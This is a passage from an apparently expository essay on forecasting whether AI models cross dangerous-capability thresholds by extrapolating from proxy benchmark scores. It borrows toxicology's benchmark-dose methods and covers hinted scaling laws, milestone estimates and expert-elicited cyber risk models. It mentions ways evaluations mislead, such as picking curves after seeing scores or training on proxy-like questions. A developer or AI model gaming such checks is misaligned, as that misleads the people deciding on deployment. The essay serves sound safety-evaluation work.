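The solution was to use the fitted curve only where there are data. The analyst estimates the *benchmark dose*, the dose that causes a modest extra risk, often 10%. To allow for sampling error, regulators normally take the lower end of its confidence interval as the *point of departure*. Below that dose, they use a fixed rule instead of the fitted curve.

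The benchmark dose depends far less on the choice of curve. In the hypothetical experiment, it is 50 mg/kg on four of the curves and 40 mg/kg on the one-hit curve, where its lower confidence limit is about 28 mg/kg.

Analysts can reduce the remaining disagreement by averaging several curves, giving more weight to those that fit better. Since 2017, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has preferred model averaging for estimating benchmark doses, and in 2022 it recommended a Bayesian version. Averaging works reasonably well at this step because all the curves have to pass near the same observations.

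Averaging the curves is much less reliable at lower doses. If all five curves get equal weight, the average risk reaches one in a million at 0.0013 mg/kg. Leaving out the one-hit and multistage curves raises that dose to about 0.03 mg/kg, more than 20 times as much. All five curves fit the data, so fit can't justify either choice. The average mostly follows whichever curve in the set predicts the highest risk, so whether a curve is included matters more than its exact weight.

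Below the point of departure, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often draws a straight line to zero extra risk at zero dose. Under its 2005 cancer guidelines, it does so for chemicals that cause mutations by reacting with DNA, and by default when nobody knows how a chemical causes cancer. On this line, reducing the extra risk from 10% to one in a million means dividing the dose by 100,000, so a point of departure of 28 mg/kg becomes 0.00028 mg/kg. If there is good evidence that risk is not proportional to dose at low doses, the agency can instead divide the point of departure by safety factors.

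The straight line is cautious here, although it was the most permissive curve in the AI example. There, the analyst extends the line past its two anchors, with no known point beyond them to constrain it. The regulators' line connects two fixed points, the point of departure and the origin, where zero dose causes zero extra risk. If the true curve gets steeper as the dose rises, it lies below the line everywhere between those points, so the line overestimates the risk.

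Some possible curves rise above the line at low doses. The one-hit curve gets slightly flatter as the dose rises, so a line drawn from its benchmark dose understates the low-dose risk by about 5%. A curve that rose very steeply at first and then levelled off could exceed the line by much more.

There is also a biological argument for the line. If the chemical adds to a process that already causes some cancers, unexposed animals are already partway up the curve. A small extra dose then moves them a short distance along it, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. This explains why a log-probit fit that ignores background tumours can give very low risks. But Idahosa-Taylor notes that the chemical and the background process may not add together.

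European regulators have generally calculated a *margin of exposure* instead of stating a risk. The margin is the point of departure divided by the dose people actually receive, and regulators treat a margin above 10,000 as a low concern. In the example, people could receive up to 0.0028 mg/kg. Idahosa-Taylor argues that calling a margin safe enough implies that the corresponding risk is tolerable, even though the margin looks free of any assumption about low doses. If risk falls along a straight line from 10% at the point of departure to zero at zero dose, a margin of 10,000 corresponds to a risk of one in 100,000. The risk would be lower on a steeper curve, so two chemicals with the same margin can carry different risks.

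Each rule has critics. Many toxicologists, for example, consider the straight line far too conservative because it assigns some risk to even the smallest dose. British agencies traditionally preferred to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which requires no curve but gives no way to decide which chemicals matter most. The fixed rules allow consistent decisions about many chemicals, but they don't measure the true risk at low doses, and nobody can easily check whether a limit is ten times too strict or too lenient.

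### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like these engineers and toxicologists, evaluators of AI models have few observations and must make a decision about conditions outside them. But dose and temperature are physical quantities, so an extra milligram is the same amount of a chemical at any dose. A proxy score depends on which questions the test contains, so an extra ten points may represent a small improvement on one part of a test and a large one on another. Toxicologists also have to choose between dose and log dose when they fit a curve, but the number of molecules gives them a reason to draw the final line in plain dose. Evaluators have no comparable reason to prefer raw scores to log-odds.

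The regulators' line also needs an origin, which for a chemical is a dose of zero. A model that scores zero on a proxy test may still be useful, because a hard test gives many weak models the same zero. On a log-odds scale, a score of zero lies at minus infinity, so it can't serve as the origin. A trial's internet-only group shows the success rate without a model, but not which proxy score corresponds to no help.

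Even with a suitable origin, the line would help only with weak models. A model stronger than every anchor has no fixed point above it. An outcome rate can't exceed 100%, but nobody knows at what proxy score it would reach that limit, or whether it ever would.

Experimenters also have less control over AI models than over doses. A toxicologist who doubts the curve can test the same chemical on more animals at a dose between those already tested. AI evaluators have to work with the models that exist, and two models with the same score may differ in ways that affect how well they perform the harmful task. A company can train a model on questions like those in the proxy, which raises the score without necessarily making the model more dangerous.

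## Collecting data that reach the threshold

AI evaluators can only test models that exist, but they can replace some of the extrapolation with measurements. They can study a stronger model, make the outcome task easier, count partial progress, or act on a lower threshold that the anchors already reach. Each option requires a new assumption, which may be easier to check than the shape of a curve.

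### A stronger or better-equipped model

Suppose the developer in the invented example runs a fourth anchor study, again with 50 participants, on a model that scores 85. The table first gives the outcome rate each curve predicts for this study when the curve passes through the two original outer anchors. Suppose 20 participants then succeed, a rate of 40%. The last two columns come from curves that pass through this result and the anchor at 60.

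| Curve | Predicted rate at 85 | New forecast at 88 | New clearing score, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 33% | 42.4% | 97.5 |
| Probit | 39% | 42.8% | 95.8 |
| Logistic | 41% | 42.9% | 95.3 |
| Complementary log-log | 43% | 43.1% | 94.2 |
| Log | 48% | 43.5% | 93.0 |
| Cauchy | 70% | 43.8% | 92.7 |

The forecasts for the new model, which scored 88, used to range from 34% to 75%. They now differ by less than two percentage points, and the model passes on every curve.

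The fourth study doesn't show which curve is right. Its standard error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to reliably distinguish only the Cauchy curve from the rest. The line and the log curve are 15 percentage points apart, and even the best cut-off between them would pick the wrong one more than 10% of the time. But the choice hardly matters when the curve has to be extrapolated by only three more proxy points.

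Sampling error is now the bigger problem. A logistic curve fitted to all four anchors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 58% for the new model, which is much narrower than the earlier 9% to 87% but still includes the threshold. If the true rate is 43%, a study of the new model itself would need about 200 participants to bring the upper limit below 50%. If 35 people had succeeded in the fourth study, as the Cauchy curve predicts, the developer wouldn't need a curve, because a model weaker than the new one would already have exceeded the threshold.

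Finding a strong model in time is the hard part. Hong and colleagues ran their wet-lab trial in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February. By then, the obstacles participants faced may have changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. It gives the example of a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong DNA fragments and a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. If bad advice was a large part of what stopped participants, the outcome rate could rise faster with newer models than the old anchor suggests.

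An evaluator can also give an existing model more computing time, better software or a more skilled user. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models got further through a simulated attack on a company's network when allowed to process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

Using such a result as an anchor assumes that a better-equipped model lies on the same curve as a stronger one. The evaluator must at least repeat the proxy test with the same equipment. Otherwise the anchor pairs the higher outcome rate with the old proxy score, which places it too far to the left. Even with a new score, the equipment may not help equally with the proxy test and the outcome being measured. A search tool might help the model answer many proxy questions without making anyone better at laboratory work.

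### An easier version of the outcome task

Most anchor studies already use an easier or safer task than the real one. Participants in the wet-lab trial worked with a harmless virus. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off security alerts, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Failure at a task that is easier in every respect is good evidence of failure at the real one, but success is much weaker evidence of success unless the evaluator knows how much easier the task is.

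Suppose the participants in the invented example receive some materials ready-made, and this triples everyone's odds of success. On the logistic curve, tripling the odds has the same effect as raising the proxy score by ln(3)/0.0405, or 27 points. The success rate with the old model, which scores 60, then rises from 20% to 43%. The curve forecasts the same rate for a stronger model, with a proxy score of 87, on the full task, so testing the old model on the easier task can substitute for testing the stronger one on the full task.

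This works only if the help is equivalent to the same increase in proxy score for every model. The link function determines how that increase changes the outcome rate at each score, so an easier task can also help choose the link. Suppose the materials raise the rate at a score of 60 from 20% to 43%, and shift every model equally on the scale of the true link. The rate at a score of 40 would then rise from 10% to 33% on the linear curve, 27% on the probit, 25% on the logistic, 23% on the complementary log-log, 21% on the log curve and 15% on the Cauchy. These predictions are much further apart than those at a score of 50 on the full task, and testing them doesn't require a stronger model. But if weak models make worse use of the materials, the evaluator will mistake that for a different curve.

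### Hinted scaling laws

In a forecasting method for benchmark scores, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, vary the amount of help systematically. They wanted to predict a large model's accuracy from small models that score near zero, where the ordinary scores show no trend. So they gave the small models hints of adjustable strength, H, in three ways:

- In truncation, the model sees the first part of a correct solution, and H is the share it sees.
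- In masking, the model sees the whole solution with random words hidden, and H is the share of words left visible.
- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model influences every word of the answer. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and this method adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own.

When H is zero, the model attempts the original benchmark without help. The solutions used for truncation and masking leave out the final answer so that a model can't copy it.

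For each family of models and type of hint, van Adrichem and colleagues fit one formula to all the scores:

L(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L)σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, or of the number of parameters if the compute varies in less controlled ways. As before, σ is the logistic function and A is the ceiling. On the right-hand side, L is the level that the sigmoid approaches at the bottom, and F is a minimum that lets accuracy stay flat for weak models before rising. Apart from F and a term for the hint, this is the sigmoid described earlier, with its own floor and ceiling.

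Because C and H enter as a weighted sum, one unit of H always has the same effect as β₂/β₁ units of C. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 4, for example, a hint of 0.5 would help as much as multiplying the compute by 100. To make a forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues test the small models at every hint level and estimate the six numbers from the scores. The hinted scores let them estimate the slope, which they couldn't do from near-zero scores alone. They then evaluate the formula at the large model's C with H set to zero.

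Their most detailed test used Delphi, a series of language models trained with 12 different amounts of compute. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Logit mixing predicted that score to within 3 percentage points from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute only reduced the error to 12 points. When fitted to just the three smallest models, the standard curve predicted too high a score.

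They also tested four families of publicly released models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across all families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The error fell most in a forecast based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. The standard curve predicted a score near 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%, while the average of truncation and masking was off by 3.0 points.

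That average beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. The comparisons are far from independent, because they cover only five combinations of model family and benchmark, with different numbers of small models in the fit. Part of the gain may also come from the formula, since the standard curve has two adjustable numbers and always runs from 0 to 100%. Xu and colleagues had already found that leaving out a floor can make a forecast badly wrong.

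The method failed in several cases. The Delphi forecasts with logit mixing missed by 3.3 points on average when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged repeated training runs at each model size, but by 10.2 points when they used only the original run. Developers rarely train a large model more than once. When forecasts for the same models extended beyond a tenfold increase in compute, truncation and masking erred badly in opposite directions, and only their average did well.

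When a larger Qwen2.5 model acted as the teacher, the smaller models outscored the bigger ones at intermediate hint levels. A weak model often assigns similar probabilities to several next words, so the same amount of mixing gives the teacher more influence. At H = 1, where the two models ranked different words highest, the mixture followed the teacher in 51% of cases for the smallest model and 37% for one 14 times its size. Putting both models' logits on a common scale mostly fixed this, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose that correction after seeing the problem.

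A hint can also make a test easier without adding any information about the models. Suppose the hint gives the right answer with probability H. The score is then H + (1 − H)q, where q is the unhinted score. Every model with q = 0 scores H, so the hinted scores can't show which of these models is closest to succeeding without a hint.

### Hints for dangerous tasks

No one has shown that the method works for dangerous tasks. The tests used mathematics problems and exam questions. Each fit covered models from a single family, but anchor studies usually have to combine models from different companies. When van Adrichem and colleagues used masking to rank models from several families on AIME, the families benefited from the hints at different rates and their curves crossed, which a fixed conversion rate between hints and capability can't describe.

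The exchange rate wasn't quite constant within families either. In the Delphi data, the largest departures from a constant rate were where success is rare. An inability argument with a low decision threshold depends on that part of the curve.

These hints also require correct solutions with readable reasoning. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had frontier models write ten solutions to each problem and then remove the answers. The equivalent for a biological weapon would be a collection of working recipes, which evaluators may not want to create even if they could. For AI agents, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish it. They left safety evaluations to future work.

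Testing hints on people in a laboratory would be expensive. Testing three models at 11 hint levels with 50 participants each would take 1,650 people, more than ten times as many as in the wet-lab trial. Even three hint levels would take 450. Automated cyberattacks need no volunteers, but van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one run of AISI's simulated attack costs $3,000 to $5,000. Ten runs for each of three models at 11 hint levels would cost about $1 million to $1.7 million.

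A hint may also remove a different obstacle from the one a stronger model would overcome. *LabBench*, a company blog post (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), describes 20 tasks in which an AI agent reads real laboratory records and has to choose the next experiment. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. According to the post, one-sentence hints show that the agents had the knowledge they needed but rarely chose the right next step on their own. Scores with such hints may be better evidence of what a model knows than of how well a stronger model would choose the next step.

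### Partial progress

The evaluator can also keep the task the same and record how far each attempt gets. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for every laboratory task. For growing cells, full success meant transferring them to fresh dishes three times in a row with more than 85% alive, and the milestone was one transfer with more than 70% alive. The group with language models did better on the milestones of every task except virus production. But the milestones came late in the protocols and missed much of the early progress, so Hong and colleagues later counted 22 smaller steps.

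They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is more precise than the separate ones if the models' effects are similar enough across tasks that data from one task help estimate the effect on another.

AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished in ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. With all-or-nothing scoring, every earlier model would have scored zero, even though Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average.

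A forecaster still has to convert the average number of steps completed into a chance of finishing. If the steps come in a strict order, all are equally hard, and one failure ends the attempt, then an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of completing all 32. An average of 22 implies a 46% chance. The observed rates were lower, at 0 and 30%, although with ten attempts the gaps could be due to chance. Unusually hard steps near the end would also explain the gaps, and a forecaster using Opus 4.6's results could have learned little about steps it never reached.

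Evaluators can get data on late steps by starting the model from prepared intermediate states. The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates the chance of completing a task by multiplying the success rates of its separate stages. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with complete runs of ten tasks. The success rate in complete runs fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task when a run had to pass every milestone in order, but for seven when any correct final answer counted. Under the looser rule, the method consistently underestimated success because models could reach the answer by other routes. In a safety case, this error would make a model look less capable than it is.

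A related method lets an expert choose among the model's proposed next actions and lowers the estimated success rate to account for the help. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success even more. Choosing the model's i-th most likely proposal multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so choosing even the most likely one halves it. A ten-step task would therefore get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024, even if the model would almost always get all ten steps right by itself.

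Even when models fail every run, the risk implied by the results depends on whether an attacker keeps their progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a task with four milestones, at each of which two models had failed all ten runs. It calculated how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the attacker keeps every milestone already passed, the limit is only 10.

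This is because the attacker needs four successes in a row if a failure resets progress, but only four in total if it doesn't. If each milestone has a small success rate p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ with resets and (Bp)⁴/24 without them. Doubling the attempts therefore doubles the risk with resets but multiplies the risk without them by 16. Laboratory work is probably closer to the case without resets. Participants in the wet-lab trial, for example, could repeat each task as often as they liked.

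Milestones with resets save a lot of testing, because the 40 failures support about the same limit on the success rate of one complete attempt as 61,000 failures in a row at the whole task. But Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that a prepared state is at least as favourable as any state an attacker would reach, and that there is no other route to the goal. They also assume that earlier successes never raise the chance of the next one above the measured rate. For example, if the same hidden weakness made all four stages easy, and 1% of targets had it, the chance of success would be 1%, not the one in 100 million found by multiplying the four stages' 1% rates. The milestone runs don't test any of these assumptions.

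### A warning threshold inside the observed range

A developer can also use the existing anchors to set an earlier threshold that triggers precautions, such as safeguards or a new anchor study. In the invented example, a warning threshold of 15% lies inside the observed range of outcome rates. The six curves reach 15% at scores between 50 and 53, but they reach 50% at scores between 76 and 120. The choice of curve therefore barely affects when the warning comes. The drawback is that the developer will sometimes take expensive precautions for a model that turns out to be harmless.

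This approach assumes that the developer has enough time to respond before a model reaches the decision threshold. The strongest original anchor has an outcome rate of 20%. From there, the rate reaches 50% after another 60 proxy points on the linear curve, but after only 16 on the Cauchy curve. The new model scored 28 points above that anchor, so on the Cauchy curve it could pass the decision threshold before anyone had responded to a warning. Even without an exact forecast, the developer needs a limit on how steeply the curve can rise, and has to test often enough that no model gains too many points between tests.

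Testing only at each release may be too infrequent. In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as before. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had previously finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. These samples are small, but AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new model release.

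A warning threshold can't help in this way if the decision threshold is 1%, because all the anchors are already above that rate. The developer would need a lot of data from much weaker models. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's outcome rate is below 1% would require about 300 participants to try the task and all fail.

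## Deciding and reporting when the curve is unknown

New anchor studies take months, and a developer may have to decide about a model before a new study is finished. The developer then needs a rule for deciding when curves that fit the existing anchors equally well give different forecasts. In the invented example, the forecasts for the new model, which scored 88, range from 34% to 75%, on both sides of the 50% decision threshold. The rules below would not all lead to the same decision about that model.

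### What a rising curve allows without a formula

Some decisions need no curve at all. Suppose only that the outcome rate never falls as the proxy score rises, a property called monotonicity. The rate f(x) at a score x then has two limits:

highest rate at any anchor scoring x or less ≤ f(x) ≤ lowest rate at any anchor scoring x or more

If there is no anchor on one side, the limit on that side is 0 or 100%.

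An evaluator can therefore clear a model without choosing a curve if an anchor with the same or a higher score has an outcome rate whose whole confidence interval is below the threshold. A model is over the threshold if an anchor with the same or a lower score has an interval entirely above it. Monotonicity does not settle any other case.

With the 50% threshold, the evaluator can clear every model that scores 60 or less, because the upper end of the interval for the anchor at 60 is about 34%. If the threshold were 25%, the evaluator could clear only models that score 40 or less, because the upper end is 22% at 40 but about 34% at 60, even though the observed rate at 60 is only 20%. A study of about 250 participants at 60, with the same 20% rate, would lower the upper end there to 25%.

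Even the weakest anchor, which scores 40, is over the 1% threshold. Monotonicity therefore implies that every model scoring 40 or more is over it too, and can't show that any model is under it.

The new model scores higher than every anchor, so if we assume only that the outcome rate never falls as the proxy score rises, its rate could be anything from 20% to 100%. More participants in the existing studies would make the lower bound more precise but wouldn't reduce the upper bound. That assumption alone therefore can't show that a model scoring above the top anchor is below the capability threshold.

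To clear it, the developer has to add a limit on how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the outcome rate grows by at most s percentage points per proxy point. Then

f(88) ≤ 20 + 28s

and this stays below 50 only if s is less than 1.07. Between scores of 40 and 60 the rate rose by 0.5 points per proxy point on average, so the developer must argue that it never climbs much more than twice as fast. If the calculation starts from the upper confidence limit of 34% instead of 20%, s has to stay below 0.6, which leaves almost no room. The Cauchy curve fitted to the outer anchors climbs by as much as 2.7 points per proxy point. I find this a more useful number to argue over than the name of a link function, because people who know the task may have a view on whether such a jump is plausible.

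Monotonicity can also fail, because individual models scatter around the curve. For example, one model may have been trained on questions similar to those in the proxy test, or another may have refused to answer many of them. Before clearing a model because a higher-scoring one proved harmless, an evaluator should test both with the same prompting and tools and check that there is a gap between their scores.

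### Requiring every curve to clear

A cautious rule is to declare a set of curves beforehand and clear a model only if it passes on every one. The clearing score is then the lowest that any curve in the set gives. For the six curves, this is 76.2, from the Cauchy curve, so the new model fails.

Under this rule, the developer doesn't have to know which curve is right, only that the set contains one at least as pessimistic as the truth. The rule also avoids arguments over which curve to use when the choice wouldn't change the decision. For example, a model that scores 70 passes on all six curves.

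The weakness is that the verdict depends on which curves are in the set. With only the linear, probit, logistic and complementary log-log curves, the clearing score is 90.2 and the new model passes. Adding the log curve lowers it to 86.4, and adding the logistic curve on the log-odds of the proxy score lowers it to 85.7. A logistic curve with a 9% floor would lower it to 74.2. Adding a curve can never raise the clearing score. For any score above 60, some rising curve passes through all three anchors and exceeds 50% before that score, so a developer who admitted every rising curve would be left with the monotone limit and could clear nothing above 60.

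The developer therefore needs a reason for each curve it leaves out. When all the curves fit the data, that reason has to come from knowledge of the task, such as evidence that success depends on many small influences rather than a few extreme ones. The developer also needs to settle on its reasons before it sees its model's score, because once it knows the model scored 88, it can tell which curves to drop to get the conclusion it wants.

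If the logistic curve is right, this cautious rule unnecessarily holds back every model that scores between 76 and 94. With the 1% threshold, the rule clears no model, because only the line reaches 1% at a score above zero.

### Fixing one pessimistic curve

Fygenson offers a more formal way to be cautious. He treats the link function as a decision weighting function, which economists use to describe how people weigh uncertain outcomes. He then orders distributions by how pessimistic they are, so a decision-maker can pick a curve that matches a chosen outlook.

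His framework separates model uncertainty within the range of the data from model uncertainty beyond it. More observations can reduce the first kind, but the second "cannot be data driven". Beyond the data, he therefore uses models without a fixed formula and constrains them to match the decision-maker's degree of pessimism. For an AI evaluator, this means acknowledging that the curve above the top anchor is partly a policy choice, and making that choice openly.

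In the invented example, the natural choice is the Cauchy, which gives the highest rate of the six curves at every score outside the anchors. The clearing score is again 76.2. But at a score of 50, between the anchors, the Cauchy gives the lowest rate of the six, so it is the least pessimistic there. It was also more permissive than the logistic about weaker models when the anchors had high success rates. A developer who commits to the Cauchy before running any anchor studies could therefore end up with a permissive curve by accident. It's safer to commit to a curve after the anchor results are in but before anyone knows the new model's score.

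Statisticians disagreed about the framework when it appeared. *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook* (2008), Xuming He's editorial introducing the paper and its discussion, reports that some discussants proposed other definitions of pessimism. McCullagh and Bernardo objected, more basically, that the approach lacks a loss function (a statement of how bad each kind of mistake would be) that is independent of the model. The editorial concedes that the method "does not hand you a decision at all". Its example is He's own shares in a mortgage lender during the credit crisis. Both his optimism about the market and his ability to afford the loss were reasons to keep them.

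The same objection applies to safety cases. A developer might set a low threshold because a mistake would be catastrophic, then choose the Cauchy curve for the same reason. That would count the stakes twice, and a reviewer couldn't tell how cautious the result is.

### Averaging the curves

With equal weights, the six forecasts for the new model average 49.0%, so the model passes by one percentage point. The clearing score is about 88.9. The average would rise to 52% without the line, making the model fail, and would fall to 44% without the Cauchy.

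Averaging is appealing because no single extreme curve determines the result. Analysts usually adjust the weights to fit the data by multiplying each curve's starting weight by the probability of the observed results under that curve. In the example, this barely changes the weights, which all stay between 16% and 17%.

Larger anchor studies would help only with curves that differ at the anchors. The two logistic curves, one on the raw proxy score and one on its log-odds, can fit any set of results there equally well, because the anchors are evenly spaced on both scales. If w is the weight on the log-odds version before the studies and w′ the weight afterwards, and the starting assumptions about the two curves' rates at the anchors are the same, then

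w′/(1 − w′) = w/(1 − w) × 1

Adding participants doesn't change the weights. The averaged forecast for the new model is 43.8% plus 11.2 percentage points times w, the weight on log-odds, so it reaches 50% when w is about 0.56. An analyst who slightly prefers raw scores would clear the model, but one whose weight on log-odds is above that level would not.

Even with sensible weights, the average can hide what matters. It is below the threshold in the example, yet two of the six curves put the model above it, which on equal weights is a one-in-three chance. If harm grows in proportion to the outcome rate, the average is a fair summary. If crossing the threshold is itself the thing to avoid, the developer should look at the chance of crossing, q, and at the costs. Suppose clearing a dangerous model is k times as bad as holding back a harmless one. Clearing is then the better choice only if

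kq < 1 − q, which means q < 1/(k + 1)

With q at one-third, k has to be below 2. A developer who considers the dangerous mistake ten times as bad as the other (k = 10) would need q below about 9%. This keeps the stakes separate from the curve, as McCullagh and Bernardo wanted, although q still depends on weights that can't be checked against the anchors.

With the 1% threshold, no model passes on the average forecast, because it is still 2.2% at a proxy score of zero. This assumes the analyst raises the line's impossible forecast of −10% at that score to zero. Otherwise the average falls to 0.6%, and a model that scores zero passes.

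### A fixed rule beyond the anchors

Toxicologists trust a fitted curve only down to a dose within the data, called the point of departure, and apply a fixed rule below it. For stronger AI models, a similar rule could be a straight line from the top anchor to an assumed outcome rate of 100% at a perfect proxy score. In the example, the line rises two percentage points per proxy point, reaches 50% at a score of 75, and gives the new model a rate of 76%. If the line starts from the upper confidence limit of 34% instead, the clearing score drops from 75 to about 70.

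Every developer would use the same line, and none could adjust it to suit a result. All six curves reach 50% later than the line does. But the line's end point is an assumption, and a curve that rises early and then levels off can still rise above the line. For example, the logistic curve with a 9% floor reaches 50% at 74.2.

For weaker models, a straight line from 10% at a score of 40 to 0% at a score of 0 would reach 1% at a score of 4. The line is useful only if a score of 0 means that the model gives no help, which a hard test can't establish.

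Toxicologists still dispute whether to assume a straight line at low doses. According to Fygenson (2010), in *Pessimistic Modeling in the Benchmark Dose Method*, regulatory agencies claim that this assumption is inherently conservative. Rhomberg (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate*, objects to making it a general default for harms other than cancer, arguing that such a change would first need a rigorous examination of the science. A fixed rule for AI would likewise need a separate justification for each kind of harm, because a rule that seems cautious for novices in a laboratory may not be cautious for automated cyberattacks.

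The table applies the rules to the invented example, ignoring sampling error in the fitted curves.

| Rule | Clearing score, 50% threshold | Model that scored 88 | Clearing score, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity alone | 60 | Not cleared | None |
| Line from the top anchor to 100% | 75 | Not cleared | 4, if zero means no help |
| All six curves must clear | 76.2 | Not cleared | None |
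| Cauchy curve fixed beforehand | 76.2 | Not cleared | None |
| Equal average of six curves | 88.9 | Cleared | None |

A developer can use different rules for different decisions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. An AI developer could use the monotone limit or a fixed line to decide whether to release a model that might contribute to mass casualties. An average would be good enough for deciding which model to put through the next anchor study.

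### Expert estimates in place of anchor studies

The main published attempts to turn AI test scores into probabilities of harm use expert judgment instead of an anchor study. In a pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would successfully create malware with the help of an AI model. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group's chance without AI was 25%.

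The experts saw five Cybench challenges, ordered by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each challenge, they assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They worked in two groups, gave an estimate, discussed it and gave a final one. For the 5.5-hour challenge, three experts in one group settled on 70%, 70% and 75%, while two in the other both settled on 38%.

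The higher group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The lower group replied that the challenges are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. The groups disagree about how far a high proxy score can raise the outcome rate, and more Cybench results would not settle that.

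Murray and colleagues joined the estimates with what they call Bayesian interpolation, which gives less weight to points where the experts disagree. They present the curve as an illustration of the trend and name no link function or other formula for it.

The published estimates show where that omission matters. The higher group's average rises from 39% for a challenge of about two hours to 58% for one of about four hours. If the decision threshold were 50%, a straight line between those points would cross it at 192 minutes, or at 182 minutes if the horizontal axis is the logarithm of time. The lower group never reaches 50%, so the analyst has to extrapolate from its last two points. A straight line through them reaches 50% at about 9 hours on the plain scale and more than 11 hours on the log scale. Even so, these crossing times differ much more between the two groups than between the two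 scales.

### SaferAI's risk models

In December 2025 the same research organisation, SaferAI, published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at every necessary step, and the damage. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year.

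Most of the estimates depend on a score from Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. Nine experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI capability. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts.

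In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask for estimates at about five levels, which analysts can later interpolate and extrapolate into an explicit function. They don't say which function to use. They specify beta distributions for the experts' uncertainty, but these describe the spread of opinion at a single level, not how the estimates change between levels.

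The published cyber models use steps instead of a smooth curve. Experts gave estimates only for certain benchmark tasks, and an AI model that scores between two of those tasks gets the estimates for the easier one. Rounding down gives the lower of the two monotone limits. It may suit a rough picture of current risk, but a developer who wants to show that an AI model is safe would have to round up to the harder task.

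To extrapolate beyond current models, the experts imagine a system that solves harder tasks than any existing one and estimate what it could do for an attacker. Murray and colleagues consider this a strength, because a trial can only test systems that exist. The experts' estimates of total risk had heavier tails at higher capability levels, as they should when the experts are further from the evidence. But nobody can inspect the curve each expert is applying. The capability levels also stop at the hardest task, so all models that saturate the benchmarks get the same estimates.

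The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a model that could solve a harder task than for one that could solve only easier tasks, even though the prompt stated that the first model could solve all the easier ones. The human experts' combined estimates rose steadily with task difficulty. Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing all the tasks at once may have pushed the human experts towards rising estimates, or that the language model's judgement of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than the official ranking. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

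Critics have questioned whether such detailed models are worth the trouble. Experts who knew everything about a new AI system might predict the damage better directly than by starting from two benchmark scores and multiplying a long series of estimates. They could allow for more attackers joining in once an attack becomes profitable, and for defenders responding. The SaferAI models hold defences constant and treat many of the quantities as independent. However, explicit estimates let experts see exactly where they disagree, which a single overall figure does not. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and Touzet and colleagues list validating the links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as work still to be done.

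### Capability levels and company decisions

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes another approach in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. Its evaluators group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot the success rate against difficulty. A model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%.

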